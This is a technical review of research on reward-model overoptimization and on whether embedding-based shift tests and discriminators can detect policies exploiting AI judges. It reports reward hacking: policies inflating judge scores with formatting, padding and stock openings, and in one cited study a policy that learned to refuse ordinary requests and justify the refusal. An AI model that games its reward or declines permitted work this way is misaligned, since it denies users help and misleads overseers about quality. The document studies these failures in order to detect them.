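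The formulas above assume that someone knows the bonus. To measure what happens with real judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. Later studies copied this design. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues used up to 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized policies against the smaller models.

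As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described this with simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − γ · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − γ · log d)

Here α and γ are constants fitted to the data. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

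Simple noise in the judge cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the judge's errors were normally distributed, independent of quality, and had a quarter of the variance of the human scores. Each extra point from the judge would then reflect, on average, 0.8 points of quality and 0.2 points of error, so quality would rise more slowly than the judge's score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must also have made another kind of error. These could be errors that become much larger in unusual responses.

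They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially at a low KL. A team therefore can't use a KL limit to tell how far the policy has moved into the judge's errors. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL.

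These experiments used GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

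*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In the model, quality can improve at most in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the KL budget. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of KL. The model is stylized in that it treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others.

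The researchers tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly with more comparisons, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They did not train a new policy, but selected or reweighted responses that a fixed policy had already written.

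### Training against judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning against modern judges, comparing those that output a score directly with those that write out their reasoning first. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores to serve as judges. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning.

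Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that were new to the judges. During training, both the judge and the gold model scored the policies' answers to another 1,000 prompts.

Nearly every policy ended with almost the highest possible score from its own judge, but the gold model's scores depended on the type of judge. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold model before any policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

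| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold model's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Direct, 14 billion, with grading criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, without the imitation stage | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

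A judge's agreement with the gold model on stored answers did not predict what would happen when policies trained against it. The direct judge with grading criteria agreed with the gold model more closely than any reasoning judge in the table, yet policies still exploited it. Larger direct judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the largest direct judge, and the policies still exploited it at every weight. The odds formula may explain why, though it applies only loosely here. The training algorithm rescales the scores for each prompt so that their standard deviation is 1. Even with a weight of 0.1, the formula would multiply the odds of a feature worth one standard deviation by about exp(10), or 22,000.

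The policy with the strongest results, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that made declining look correct. Until the researchers read the outputs, the rising gold scores had looked like a success for the reasoning judges. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. The gold model gave these answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

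The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had by then discovered an effective strategy. Exponential growth in a feature's odds would also produce a delay, because going from 0.1% to 3% of responses would take about as long as going from 3% to 50%. A team that checks outputs only occasionally might see the feature in almost no responses at one checkpoint and in most responses at the next.

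The result also weakens the evidence from every experiment that uses a gold model in place of people. When a policy fools both its judge and the gold model, the experiment records an improvement. A team that checked its judge against fresh labels from a stronger AI model could be falsely reassured in the same way. This exploit would probably set off any generic shift detector, because refusals look nothing like normal answers. So the study shows that optimization can find errors shared by several judges, but it is not an example of a detector missing an exploit.

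### Templated openings

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a less conspicuous change. Its method uses a lie detector, a classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to select the responses that need a careful and expensive label. The labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The experiments covered Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

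Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for exploits by having GPT-4o rate the policies' responses for odd text and repeated phrasing. In the smallest Qwen model, nearly all responses opened with "Unfortunately", followed by a stock phrase announcing a disclosure. Many of these responses were truthful, which suggested to them that the model had learned a style that earned high rewards whatever the content. The Llama models showed only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information.

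The researchers kept the KL divergence during reinforcement learning close to 0.15. If that figure covers a whole response, it is too small for a rare opening to become nearly universal, so most responses must have used the template before reinforcement learning began. That is possible because the policies were first fine-tuned on preferred answers. If the figure is an average per token, a 100-token response can diverge by about 15 nats, which is more than enough to make even a very rare opening universal. The finding therefore shows that a finished policy can settle on one template for truthful and deceptive answers alike, but it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. The size of any judge error is also unknown, because people did not rate the same answers with and without the template.

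## How little must a text change for the judge to be wrong?

An exploit that appears in most responses may still be only a small part of each one. Whether a shift detector flags it depends on how far it moves a response in the detector's representation. Testing this requires measuring how much the same edit changes both the judge's score and the embedding. Few studies measure both, so most of the evidence comes from separate work on judges and on embeddings. Nearly all of it concerns texts that researchers edited on purpose, which may differ from what a policy learns to write.

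Embedding studies usually report cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### The audit in the Evaluator Stress Test

The Evaluator Stress Test edits a model's outputs and checks how the judge's score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes format edits such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. The edited text had to stay within 5% of the original's token count.

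Each edit also had to pass an automatic check that it preserved the text's meaning. Sentence-BERT, an embedding model, had to give the two versions a cosine similarity above 0.85, and another model had to assign a probability above 0.7 to each version implying the other. The format edits passed 94.2% of the time. On summaries from policies fine-tuned against an AI judge, format edits raised the judge's score by 0.23 on average, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.08.

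So an edit can move the judge's score and still leave the embedding similarity above 0.85. This alone doesn't show that embeddings respond weakly to formatting, because the audit discarded every edit below that limit. The pass rate is better evidence because it includes the discarded edits, and at least 94.2% of all edits kept a similarity above 0.85.

But a similarity of 0.85 allows an angle of 32 degrees between the embeddings. The audit did not measure how much two ordinary answers to the same prompt differ, so it is unclear whether that angle is small. The pass rate also describes only one type of embedding, and others may be more or less sensitive to the same changes.

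People checked 100 edits of each type and found about 87% equivalent in meaning to the originals. In the other 13%, the judge may have been reacting to a change in content. The paper also reports that 23 edits, or 2.6%, passed the audit although human raters saw the meaning drift, which is hard to reconcile with the 13%.

The effect on the judge is hard to interpret because Akter and colleagues report the 0.23 without a scale. In one of their case studies, the judge gave a repetitive but heavily formatted answer 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. The answer's measured sensitivity to formatting was 0.31. Formatting explains a tenth of the 3.1-point gap if that figure is in points out of ten, but all of it if the figure is on a scale from 0 to 1.

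### What sentence embeddings register

A small edit to a long text barely changes its embedding, even when the edit matters to a reader. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, took passages averaging 116 words and had a language model change one fact in each. One passage described calculations about a magnesium surface, and the language model changed the metal to beryllium. A small general-purpose embedding model gave the original and altered passages an average similarity of 0.99, an angle of about 7 degrees.

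Adeola also had the language model rewrite each passage in a different style while keeping every fact. These rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.83 to the originals. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, the embedding model placed the passage with the wrong fact closer to the original than it placed the faithful rewrite. This is partly because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. But in the quarter of cases where the rewrite added the least length, the passage with the wrong fact was still closer on average.

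For this model, distance depends mostly on how much of the text is reworded. An exploit that adds one confident but false detail to a long answer would barely increase the distance, whereas a complete change of style would increase it noticeably. The effect of reformatting probably falls between the two, since it keeps most of the words. Adeola did not test any judges, so the study doesn't show whether a judge would overrate the altered passages.

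The choice of embedding model can make stylistic exploits harder to detect. Adeola fine-tuned the same model to make its embeddings depend more on facts and less on wording. On a separate collection, the average similarity between texts with the same content in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96. That may help with checking facts, but it would be a drawback in a monitor meant to detect changes in style.

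Tiny edits can have a large effect in very short texts. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) uses MiniLM, a popular embedding model, to measure the average similarities between sentences such as "I cannot go" and slightly edited versions of them.

| Edit | Average characters changed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| British or American spelling | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Contraction | 2.5 | 0.90 |
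| Synonym | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Typing error | 1.0 | 0.78 |

A typing error moved the embedding more than a synonym did, although it changed far fewer characters, perhaps because the model split the misspelt word into unfamiliar tokens. The same error in a 300-word answer should move the embedding much less, because it would be a much smaller part of the text.

Some edits don't change a text's embedding at all. Before a model embeds a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and some tokenizers ignore capitalization. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) found that changes in capitalization had little or no effect on searches that used such models but caused large errors with case-sensitive ones. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that spaces before and after a word changed the results of some models and left others exactly the same. If two texts produce the same tokens, they have the same embedding,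 and no test on embeddings can distinguish them. Companies that sell embeddings don't publish all the details of this processing, so a team would have to embed some texts with and without these edits to find out what its model ignores.

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) seems at first to contradict the claim that small edits barely register. It tested whether five commercial embedding models ranked altered versions of a document sensibly. A version with typing errors or synonyms should be closest to the original, followed by a summary, and then by a version with negated or false statements. The best model produced this order for 31.9% of documents and the worst for 1.1%.

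Such low scores might mean that harmless surface changes move embeddings a lot. They could also mean that the false version stays too close to the original, since negating a few statements leaves most of a document intact, while a summary removes most of it. This second explanation would agree with Adeola's results, but the overall score doesn't show which part of the ranking failed.

Another test by Goel and colleagues gives clearer evidence that embeddings respond to some changes. They inserted irrelevant text or removed passages, then checked whether similarity fell in proportion to the amount. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the embedding models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, while Jaccard similarity, which measures how many words two texts share, scored 0.91. A policy that pads its answers should therefore move the embeddings, but comparing words may track the change better.

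### Style can be present in an embedding but hard to detect

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of representing text on tasks that depend on style, such as recognizing that two texts have the same author. General-purpose embeddings did poorly, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest on ordinary benchmarks. In a test on every pair of texts in a collection, it gave a pair with the same label, such as the same author, a higher cosine similarity than a pair with different labels only 51.6% of the time, where chance is 50%.

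The same embeddings did contain information about style. Rivera Soto and colleagues divided each of several linguistic features into five equally common bands, then trained simple classifiers to predict a text's band from its embedding. The classifiers chose the right band 43% of the time with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compared with 20% by chance, and 58% of the time with StyleDistance, an embedding model built to represent style.

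MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends on distances between embeddings, and style may contribute little to those distances. A discriminator can learn to give more weight to the directions that carry style, so with the same embeddings it might detect a formatting exploit that MMD misses, provided it has enough training examples. None of these studies compared the two tests on such an exploit.

A discriminator can also take the text itself as input. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the markdown in models' answers, such as bold text, headers and bullet points, and replaced everything else with a placeholder. A classifier trained on what was left identified which model had written an answer 73.1% of the time in one group of models and 77.7% in another. Accuracy fell to 38.5% for base models, which are not trained as chatbots and mostly write plain text. Different companies'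 models probably differ more in their formatting than two checkpoints of one policy do, but the result shows that a generic detector can pick up formatting differences well if its representation preserves formatting.

It is easier to detect formatting than to tell when it has misled the judge. Akter and colleagues tried several simple ways to detect answers that people had marked as exploiting the judge. They measured each method by its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Length alone scored 0.53, a style embedding 0.55, and counts of bullets and headers 0.57. Many of the answers with bullets presumably deserved the scores the judge gave them.

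### How strongly judges react to format and length

Soumik's study of AI judges found that four of five judges chose markdown far more often than people did. It measured the strength of each judge's preference by taking the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the markdown version and subtracting the share in which it chose the plain version. A judge that ignored formatting would score 0. The study used the same scale to test for a preference for longer answers, with padded versions about 2.8 times the original length.

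| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Because of these differences, training a policy against Llama's verdicts would reward padding, while training against Claude's would slightly discourage it. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favored padding could detect missing content.

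The figures measure how often a feature wins, not by how much. A judge that gave every bulleted answer an extra hundredth of a point, and never called a tie, would score +1.00. Even a bonus that small can affect training if β is small enough.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) made about the smallest format edit possible, placing a single bullet in front of a correct answer, and asked judges which version was more faithful to the facts. The bullet changed no facts, but how often judges chose the bulleted version depended on the length of the answer. Anyone comparing how a format edit affects a judge and an embedding should therefore measure both on answers of the length that the policy writes.

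### Exploits that are easy to see

Some judge errors involve drastic changes in the text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was found when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference solution to decide whether it was correct. During the run, answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving the problems and was writing generic phrases that the judge accepted.

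The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions. GPT-4o accepted such answers up to 35% of the time, and some open models accepted one of them 60% to 90% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 were much harder to fool. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, o1 wrongly accepted 0.9% of the answers on average and Claude 4 accepted 0.7%, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones, and asking a judge to reason step by step did not reliably help.

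To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had a language model write solutions to 20,000 training questions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually contained no real work, and labelled it incorrect. They added these examples to 160,000 existing ones and fine-tuned two new judges. The new judges rarely accepted the ten test answers, although the examples included none of them. The larger judge still accepted a few of them about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller one agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers, so it had not simply learned to reject more of them.

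The near-empty answers differ greatly from the full solutions the policy wrote before, so a generic detector should catch the change easily. A plot of average length, which needs no embeddings, should also catch it. Zhao and colleagues noticed the problem through ordinary measurements of this kind, which led them to read the outputs and fix the judge.

Growing length should also be easy to detect. One of the exploits Akter and colleagues found was a 40% increase in length with no added information. Suppose old answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, and the average rises to 420 with the same spread. With only 20 old and 20 new answers, comparing the averages would detect the change more than 90% of the time.

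An even larger departure from normal text can fool a reward model. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that optimization can find gibberish that highly ranked reward models prefer to good answers, although random gibberish scores poorly. The refusals that one policy learned by training against a reasoning judge are also obvious exploits.

These cases show that generic detectors can be useful, but they don't tell us what share of exploits involve large changes to the text. Researchers are more likely to notice and publish a collapsed run than a policy that has learned to add one flattering phrase, so published examples probably overrepresent obvious exploits.

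### Exploits by visible size

The table lists changes roughly from smallest to largest. No study has tested a detector on all of these types, so the last column gives expected results for exploits that appear in most responses.

| Exploit | What changes | Evidence on the size of the change | Would a test on general-purpose embeddings detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favoured word or false detail | A few characters in a long answer | Similarity of 0.99 after one altered fact (Adeola) | Probably not with samples of ordinary size |
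| A stock opening or hedging phrase | One phrase or sentence | No paired measurement | Uncertain, and less likely in long answers |
| Bullets and headers around the same content | Layout, with most words kept | At least 94.2% of edits kept a similarity above 0.85 (Akter and colleagues) | Uncertain, but a classifier that reads the markup should |
| Padding | Length and repetition | 40% longer (Akter and colleagues) | Probably, though counting words is simpler |
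| Refusals with a justification | Almost the whole answer | Found by reading the outputs | Yes |
| Near-empty answers | Almost all content disappears | Fewer than 30 tokens (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes |
| Gibberish | The text stops being readable language | Obvious to a human reader (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes |

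## Why can a small measured shift hide a large judge error?

A small distance between old and new outputs is reassuring only if it limits how much the judge's average error can have changed. Whether it does is mainly a mathematical question. The few relevant experiments are about classifying images and telling language models apart, so most of the numbers in the examples are invented.

Let P be the distribution of the old outputs and Q the distribution of the current policy's outputs for the same prompts. If a test could measure the distance between the full texts, a small value would limit the error:

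|E_Q[b] − E_P[b]| ≤ R · TV(P, Q)

Here R is the gap between the judge's highest and lowest errors. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2). If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats for a whole response and the judge's errors span two points, TV is at most 0.1 and the average error has changed by at most 0.2 points.

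This guarantee stops being informative at 2 nats, where the upper limit on TV reaches 1, the largest value TV can take. In the earlier example, it took 6.4 nats for one rare feature to spread to 96% of responses, well past that point. Tests on embeddings also measure the distance between embeddings, which can be much smaller than the distance between the texts.

### What an embedding can discard

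Let z be the embedding of a response y. The KL divergence between the two distributions of text splits exactly into two parts:

KL(texts) = KL(embeddings) + average KL(texts that share an embedding)

The second part compares how P and Q distribute probability among the texts with a given embedding, then averages over the new outputs. Neither part can be negative, so the divergence between embeddings is never larger than the divergence between texts. This is the data-processing inequality. The two divergences are equal only if the embedding keeps all the information that distinguishes old outputs from new ones.

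In the earlier example, attractively formatted answers that the judge overrated by two points rose from 5% to 50% of the responses it scored as 8. If nothing else changed, the divergence between the texts is 0.83 nats. An embedding that ignores formatting gives the plain and formatted versions of an answer the same vector, so the divergence between embeddings is zero, even though the judge's average error on these responses rose from 0.1 to 1.0 points.

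The change in average error splits in a similar way. Let m(z) be the average error on old responses with embedding z. Then

change in average error = (E_Q[m(z)] − E_P[m(z)]) + E_Q[b(y) − m(z)]

The first term is the change that comes from embeddings moving to regions where the judge's accuracy was already higher or lower. The second comes from a change in which texts map to each embedding. A test on embeddings can respond only to the first term, which is zero in the formatting example, while the second is 0.9.

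The same problem arises in domain adaptation, where researchers train a model on labelled data from one source and use it on unlabelled data from another. A popular method learns a representation in which the two sources look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out that a function sending every input to the same point makes the distance between the sources zero by any measure. They also construct a less trivial representation that makes the sources look identical but keeps enough information to classify all the data from the first source correctly. A classifier that does so gets every case from the second source wrong.

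Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a similar example with points in a square, which also works with answers. Suppose half of the old answers have headers and sound reasoning, and the other half have neither. Among the new answers, half have headers and poor reasoning, and half have sound reasoning and no headers. A judge that looks only at headers would be right about every old answer and wrong about every new one.

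A monitor that tracks headers finds them in half the answers both times. A second monitor for sound reasoning would not help, because half the answers have that both times too. Only a test of the two features together would detect the change. If the judge had relied on reasoning all along, it would still be right about every answer, with the same readings on both monitors.

Johansson and colleagues trace the problem to a standard bound from learning theory:

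error on new data ≤ error on old data + distance + λ

λ is the lowest total error, on old and new data together, that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. Johansson and colleagues show that moving to a representation can only shrink the distance and can only increase λ. A team can estimate the first two terms from the data it has, but estimating λ requires labels on the new data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects related impossibility theorems. In one, a learning algorithm can with high probability have an error above one half, even though the distance is small and the correct labels depend on the inputs in the same way in the old and new data.

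These are worst cases, and they show only that a small measured distance doesn't guarantee a small judge error. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) likewise say of monitoring, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, that a test on a representation that loses information can never guarantee to catch every shift, because different distributions may produce the same test statistic.

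Compression loses information, but it can also remove noise, and some of Rabanser and colleagues' compressed representations did better than raw pixels. Real text embeddings usually keep a feature as a small displacement rather than discarding it completely, although details such as capitalization can be an exception.

### When a small distance does limit the error

MMD has a second definition, which links it to judge error. Gao and colleagues give it in their study of altered images: MMD is the largest difference between the averages of any function over the two distributions, among functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm is a measure of how large a function is and how steeply it changes, and it depends on the kernel. If the judge error is a function of the embedding with a finite norm, dividing it by that norm puts it among the functions that MMD considers. It follows that

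|E_Q[b] − E_P[b]| ≤ ‖b‖ · MMD(P, Q)

A small MMD therefore limits the change in error, provided that ‖b‖ is not too large. How large it must be depends on how close together the embedding places responses with different judge errors. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, if two embeddings are a short distance r apart, then approximately

‖b‖ ≥ (difference in judge error) · σ/r

Suppose every plain answer has one embedding and every formatted answer has another, 0.1 bandwidths away. The judge's error is 0 for plain answers and 2 for formatted ones, so the norm of the error function is at least 2 / 0.1 = 20. If training raises the share of formatted answers from 5% to 50%, MMD is only about 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, and MMD² is about 0.002. With a norm of 20, the bound on the change in average error is 20 × 0.045 = 0.9 points, which equals the actual change.

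The bound is correct, but a small MMD does not rule out a large judge error here. If the judge instead overrated answers on one of two subjects, and the embedding placed those subjects two bandwidths apart, the norm could be as low as about 2. The same MMD would then limit the change to about 0.1 points. Generic tests are therefore better suited to errors that depend on subject matter than to errors that depend on formatting.

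Akter and colleagues' format edits raised the judge's score, yet nearly all the edited versions stayed fairly close to the originals in the embedding. This suggests that formatting errors are of the steep kind, but how steep is unknown without a comparison to ordinary answers.

A smaller bandwidth would lower the norm needed for a formatting error, but it would also make ordinary pairs of responses look almost completely dissimilar. The estimate would then depend on the few pairs that lie close together. A team also cannot calculate ‖b‖ from its calibration set, because human labels give the judge's error at a limited number of points and the error can change steeply between them. To use the bound as a guarantee, the team would have to assume a value for ‖b‖.

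Small changes to a photograph can cause large errors in real image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier name the wrong object by changing each pixel by a few percent of its range. The attacker finds these changes by optimization, which selects for the classifier's mistakes, as training against a judge selects for the judge's mistakes. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that an MMD test usually could not distinguish such images from ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues tried six kinds of attack on small colour photographs and also found that MMD with a standard Gaussian kernel failed. Tuning the kernel's bandwidth or learning the kernel from data worked much better, so the difference was detectable.

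Even comparing the MMDs of two checkpoints can mislead. Johansson and colleagues plot two invented problems. In the first, the old data cover the whole range of the new data, so the old labels are enough to learn the right answers. In the second, which has the smaller MMD, much of the new data lies where there are no old data, so the old labels are not enough. The checkpoint with the lower MMD could therefore be the one whose outputs the calibration set covers less well.

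### Searching in every direction at once

Now suppose the exploit does change the embeddings, moving their average by 0.1 standard deviations in one direction and changing nothing else. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, which are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 (identity covariance). The team wants a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. If the test statistic is roughly normal, its mean must rise by about 2.49 of the statistic's standard deviations: 1.645 to reach the alarm threshold, and another 0.84 so that the statistic exceeds the threshold 80% of the time.

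If the team knows the direction in advance, it can reduce each embedding to a single number, its position along that direction. With n responses in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). Setting 0.1 equal to 2.49 standard errors gives

n = 2 × 2.49² / 0.1² ≈ 1,240

A team that doesn't know the direction has to look in all of them. A natural statistic is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. Even without any real change, each of the 1,024 directions contributes random noise, which averages 2/n and has a standard deviation of √8/n. The team can subtract the average, but the random variation remains. Across d independent directions, it has a standard deviation of √(8d)/n, or 90.5/n for d = 1,024. The exploit adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared distance. Setting 0.01 equal to 2.49 × 90.5/n gives

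n = 2.49 × 90.5 / 0.01 ≈ 22,500

The search in all directions needs 18 times as many outputs from each policy. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the shift, but it grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

A different generic test would not do much better. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove that MMD with a Gaussian kernel has the same power as this simpler test when the distributions differ only in their averages. They also prove that, for normally distributed data with identity covariance, no test has higher power against the least favourable direction. Their results are approximations for high dimensions. The MMD result also assumes a weak shift and a bandwidth well above the typical distance between points, although their experiments suggest it also holds for the usual bandwidth. A more exact version of their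 formula raises the requirement slightly, to about 23,300.

When Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) held the KL divergence between two distributions constant, the power of MMD fell as they added dimensions, whatever bandwidth they used. Their paper, *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, identifies two reasons some researchers had believed that high dimensions did not weaken MMD. First, the error in estimating MMD does not grow with the number of dimensions, but power can still fall because the MMD itself can shrink. Second, some experiments had shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so each added dimension increased the total difference.

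A discriminator needs still more data, because it uses some responses to learn the direction and others to test it. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) analyzes a linear classifier trained on half the data. Its formula implies that the team needs about 56,000 responses per group, but it seems to overstate the noise in the held-out accuracy. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 40,000. Even a classifier using exactly the right direction would classify only 52% of responses correctly, so the team has to distinguish an accuracy slightly above 50% from luck.

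Identity covariance is a simplification, and the number of outputs actually needed could be much higher or lower. Suppose 100 directions, perhaps related to subject matter, have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 924 have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the exploit moves the average along one of the 100 wide directions by a tenth of that direction's standard deviation, the search in all directions needs about 7,000 outputs per group. A shift of the same relative size along a narrow direction is only 0.01, and the search needs about 700,000. A test along the right direction needs 1,240 in both cases.

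The second case may be closer to how general-purpose embeddings treat style. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that these embeddings contain information about style, but that style hardly affects the distances between them. The team could rescale every direction to the same standard deviation, which would bring the requirement back to 22,500, but it would first need enough old outputs to estimate the covariance well.

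### Exploits in only some outputs

The calculation so far assumes that every new output contains the exploit. If only a share p of them does, and the old outputs almost never did, the average embedding moves p times as far. The required sample sizes grow with 1/p², both for the search in all directions and for the test along the right one. The table assumes that the exploit moves an affected output by 0.1 standard deviations and that the judge overrates that output by two points.

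| New outputs with the exploit | Rise in average judge error | Outputs per group, right direction | Outputs per group, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 points | 1,240 | 22,500 |
| 50% | 1.0 point | 4,950 | 90,000 |
| 13% | 0.26 points | 73,000 | 1.3 million |

If a smaller share p of outputs uses the exploit, its effect on the average judge error also falls, but only in proportion to p. Halving p halves that effect and quadruples the number of outputs needed to detect the exploit.

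In the earlier calculation, counting a feature that had reached 13% of responses revealed the change with only 100 old and 100 new responses. The last row gives a different result because the feature is harder to see in this embedding. Someone who counts headers knows whether each answer has any. In the embedding, formatting moves an answer by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a single answer gives almost no evidence of whether it is formatted.

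If the exploit moved affected answers by three standard deviations instead, a test along the right direction would need only about 120 outputs per group, even if 13% of answers were affected, and the search in all directions would need about 1,500. Dilution is therefore most serious for exploits that barely change the embedding.

Large samples are practical because these tests need no human labels and a team can generate more outputs from either policy at any time. Searching all directions is therefore feasible for an exploit present in every output. But a test that can detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in an unknown direction will also detect harmless shifts of the same size in any other direction.

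### Discriminators that nearly always sound the alarm

A large language model fine-tuned as a discriminator can read the full text, so it avoids the information loss of a fixed embedding. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* shows how sensitive such a classifier can be. It describes a language-model-based embedding model fine-tuned on 10,000 responses each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. When tested on 1,000 more responses from each, the classifier identified the source 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

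Those models come from different companies, which makes the task easier than comparing checkpoints. The more relevant results concern closely related models:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after chat training | 96.8% | 50% |
| Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's | 98.9% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
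| The two most similar sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 50% |
| One Llama model with and without random sampling of tokens | 59.6% | 50% |

A statistical test can report a change at much lower accuracy than this. With 1,000 held-out responses from each of two sources, accuracy above about 51.8% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. All the two-way comparisons in the table are far above that.

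The last row is the most informative because it compares a model with itself. The researchers generated responses from one Llama model with four methods of choosing the next token and trained a classifier for each pair of methods. Accuracies ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%. The researchers call this only marginally better than chance, which is fair if the goal is to identify a model. But if these comparisons also held out 1,000 responses per method, four of the six would set off a discriminator test, even though the model's weights were identical. A team that changed a sampling setting between collecting its calibration set and checking the policy could get an alarm from that change alone.

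The study did not compare successive checkpoints from reinforcement learning. Two neighbouring checkpoints may differ less than any pair of models in the table, so a discriminator might not separate them. But a monitor compares the current policy with the one that produced the calibration set, and that gap can grow throughout training. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's MMD test could often detect even brief fine-tuning with far fewer responses. A strong discriminator would therefore probably separate the starting policy from most later checkpoints of a long run, though these results don't show this directly.

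Such a discriminator can also use many cues. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each response, the five-way classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. When another language model paraphrased the responses, the classifier reached 91.4%. Vocabulary, layout and content each provide evidence of the source, and a judge may overrate only one of these, or none.

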